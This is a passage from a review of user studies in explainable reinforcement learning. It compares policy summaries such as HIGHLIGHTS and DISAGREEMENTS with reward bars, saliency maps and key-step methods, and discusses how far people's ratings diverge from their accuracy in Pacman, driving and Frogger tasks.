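Septon and colleagues compared HIGHLIGHTS with reward decomposition, which explains single decisions by splitting each Q value into parts for different rewards. Their driving agents received rewards for changing lanes, speeding up and keeping to the right-hand lane, and participants had to work out which rewards each agent preferred. The researchers assigned participants to four groups, which saw either HIGHLIGHTS states or randomly sampled ones, with or without bars showing the parts of the Q values. The groups with bars saw still images, while the others watched short videos.

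After screening, 127 people remained in the driving study and 159 in a Pacman study. The bars significantly improved accuracy in both. HIGHLIGHTS significantly improved it only in Pacman. Combining HIGHLIGHTS with the bars gave no significant improvement over the bars alone.

The combination seemed to help when an agent's preferences were close. The table shows how often participants correctly identified two such preferences.

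| Explanation | Driving: speed over lane changes | Pacman: ghosts over ordinary pills |
|---|---|---|
| Random states | 18% | 12% |
| HIGHLIGHTS | 26% | 30% |
| Random states with reward bars | 44% | 20% |
| HIGHLIGHTS with reward bars | 55% | 31% |

These differences are only suggestive. In the driving case, the margins of error for 44% and 55% overlap considerably. Participants could also answer that the agent had no preference, so guessing among the three options would be right about a third of the time, and no group did better than that in the Pacman case.

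Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the task may have favoured the bars. Participants had to judge which rewards an agent preferred, and the bars showed the rewards it expected. The bars might have been less useful for finding out why the agent crashed in one run.

In 2021, Huber, Weitz and colleagues combined policy summaries with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that most influenced the agent's choice. According to Septon and colleagues, the maps added little to people's understanding. A map shows what affected a decision but not how, and the highlighting was hard to follow in a moving video. The difficulty with video was one reason they used still images for the reward bars.

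### Choosing between two agents

Separate summaries can make two agents look more alike than they are. Two good agents may have their largest action gaps in the same states and choose the same actions there, even if they behave differently elsewhere.

Amitai and Amir's method, DISAGREEMENTS, looks directly for differences between two agents. One agent plays, and at each step the method checks what the other would do. If the second agent would act differently, it takes over for a few steps before play returns to the point of disagreement. The agents then swap roles, because the leading agent determines which situations arise.

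The importance of a disagreement depends on where the two paths end:

importance = |V(end of first path) − V(end of second path)|,

where V is the sum of both agents' values for that state, after rescaling. If one car overtakes on the left and another on the right, but they end up in equally good positions, the disagreement scores close to zero. An action gap could make the same choice look important, if each agent wrongly believed that the other's move was a serious mistake.

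Amitai and Amir tested DISAGREEMENTS by asking 74 people to pick the better of two Frogger agents. The pairs came from three agents with average scores of about 110,000, 55,000 and 50,000. One group watched a separate HIGHLIGHTS video of each agent and struggled to identify the better one. The group that watched DISAGREEMENTS videos did significantly better on all three pairs.

Participants' comments suggest that a single clip misled many of them. It showed the best agent jumping between logs, which made it look indecisive. With only five clips per agent, one unusual clip can easily shape people's opinion of the whole policy.

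In a second study, 45 people compared the priorities of driving agents. DISAGREEMENTS led to significantly better answers for one pair of agents but not for the other. The HIGHLIGHTS clips of one agent all happened to show it in the bottom lane, which suggested that it preferred that lane, but the researchers had rewarded the other agent for driving there.

Admoni and colleagues tested written summaries on a similar task. Participants read a written summary or watched HIGHLIGHTS clips, then tried to pick the matching agent from three short videos. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the two kinds of summary for any of the three agents.

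### Preferences are a poor guide to accuracy

Although the written summaries didn't make people more accurate, 75.5% of the study's 192 participants thought the summaries were better than HIGHLIGHTS for understanding the agent. Some participants liked that the text interpreted the agent's behaviour for them, while viewers had to interpret the videos themselves. However, the text could mislead readers if its interpretation is wrong.

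StateMask learns where an agent can act at random without changing its return, and its user study measured only which explanations people preferred. Cheng and colleagues showed 41 people videos of a penalty shoot-out between simulated robots, with key steps highlighted by StateMask and three other methods, and asked them to choose the explanation that best matched their intuition. StateMask was the choice of 71% for a nearly optimal agent and 59% for a weaker one.

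These are clear majorities for a choice among four methods. Cheng and colleagues conclude that StateMask helps people understand the agent better, but the study didn't test understanding. An explanation can match people's intuition because it highlights the moments they already expected to matter. The correct explanation might be the least intuitive one if the agent lost because of an early mistake that nobody noticed.

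*A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) shows how far people's impressions can differ from their performance. The researchers trained four Pacman agents with different goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, and losing a life as quickly as possible. They asked 100 people to identify an agent's goal from an explanation. Each person answered four questions for each of four kinds of explanation. Because there were four possible goals, guessing would be right 25% of the time.

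| Explanation | Correct answers | Ease of identifying the goal (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation | 53.0% | 3.23 |
| Forecast of the next 40 rewards | 34.9% | 2.61 |
| Description of the next action in words | 28.7% | 3.06 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 2.72 |

People found the description of the next action almost as easy to use as the video, although it barely helped them. In the 48 cases where they felt very confident in an answer based on the description, they were right only 20.8% of the time. They found the reward forecast hardest to use, but answered correctly more often with it than with the description or the saliency map. Across participants, ratings of ease and understanding did not correlate with accuracy.

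Accuracy varied widely between goals. With the reward forecast, people were right about half the time for the agent that tried to lose a life, probably because it was the only one with negative rewards. For the other three goals, they did little better than chance. With the video, accuracy ranged from 40.5% for eating dots to 69.3% for eating energy pills and ghosts. Many people thought the agent whose goal was to eat dots was after energy pills and ghosts, since an agent chasing ghosts also eats dots.

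None of the four explanations was a key-step or sub-goal method, so the study can't show how well those methods work. It suggests that people learn more about an agent's goal from a stretch of behaviour than from one decision. But the video also contained much more information than a sentence or a single image, so its length may not have been the only reason for its success.

### The lack of a direct comparison

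None of these studies compares an explanation of how one run reached its outcome with a summary of the same agent's whole policy. Two other studies come closer to this comparison, but neither settles the question.

van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, asked 82 people to choose between example explanations. The agent in the examples had to reach a goal while avoiding traps and a monster. Participants preferred explanations of its policy to explanations of a single action. However, the policy explanations described what the agent would probably do and encounter over its next several actions. They were therefore closer to an account of one expected run than to a summary of many different situations. The researchers also point out that the best single action was usually obvious in this task,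 so participants may have found explanations of it trivial.

In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026) studied teams of agents that each follow their own policy. Their method draws a diagram of one episode, showing which agents completed each task and which tasks had to come before others. They compared this diagram with graphs that combine 100 episodes but show each agent separately. In a search-and-rescue task with nine agents, the diagram had 8 points and the graphs had 534.

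In the user study, 20 people answered questions about who could do a task, who was most likely to do it and which task had to come first. They got 4.25 out of 6 right on average with the diagrams and 3.1 with the graphs, a significant difference. But they rated the two mostly similarly, which again shows that ratings don't always reflect differences in performance.

This comparison doesn't isolate the difference between one episode and many. The graphs don't show which agents cooperate, so participants had to work that out by comparing the graphs. The diagrams also came with information from other episodes, because participants saw the three most frequent plans out of 100 and how often each occurred.

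That mixture is still promising because it shows how individual runs unfold and how common each kind is. It works best when many runs follow the same plan. In the search-and-rescue task with nine agents, each of the 100 episodes gave a different diagram, so the frequency of each exact diagram would reveal very little. However, the number of connections in a diagram took only six different values, which suggests that grouping similar runs could help.

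A direct test would need an agent with a known, occasional fault. One group could study an explanation of a failed run, while another spent the same time on a policy summary. Both groups would then answer questions about what caused the failure, how often it happens and what the agent would do in a new situation. Separate results for each question would be more informative than an overall score, because the first group could do better on the cause and worse on the frequency.

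### Choosing an explanation for the task

It makes sense to start investigating a failure with the failed run, because a summary may not include that failure, and its clips may come from runs that failed for different reasons. Key steps can narrow the search to a few decisions, which the developer can then test by changing the actions. If the agent spent a long time heading for the wrong place, its inferred sub-goals may be more useful than any single decision. The developer then has to check other runs to find out how common the problem is and whether a correction causes new failures.

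Policy summaries have the best support from user studies as a way to choose between agents. When the agents are similar, a method that looks for disagreements between them is preferable. If everyone agrees on how to measure success, average returns over many runs identify the better agent more reliably than clips or explanations. Summaries are most useful when people have different priorities. Some buyers of a self-driving car may accept a slower journey for more safety, and they can't tell from an average return which car suits them.

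People may also need to decide whether to trust an agent to act without supervision. Huang and colleagues showed people critical states from two Pong policies, one of which had trained for much longer. They asked participants whether they trusted each policy and when they would take control from it. According to Sequeira and Gervasio, seeing these states helped people reach an appropriate level of trust. One successful episode would be a much weaker reason to trust an agent, because the agent might have been lucky.

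Predicting an agent's behaviour requires knowing what it does in similar situations. For the next part of a familiar task, a sub-goal such as "heading for the door" may be enough, and SSX's results against VIPER give some support for this. Decision rules or a written summary can cover a wider range of situations. A list of key steps is less suitable for prediction. If the situation is unlike any the agent has met, running the agent in a simulator is safer than relying on an explanation of its past behaviour.
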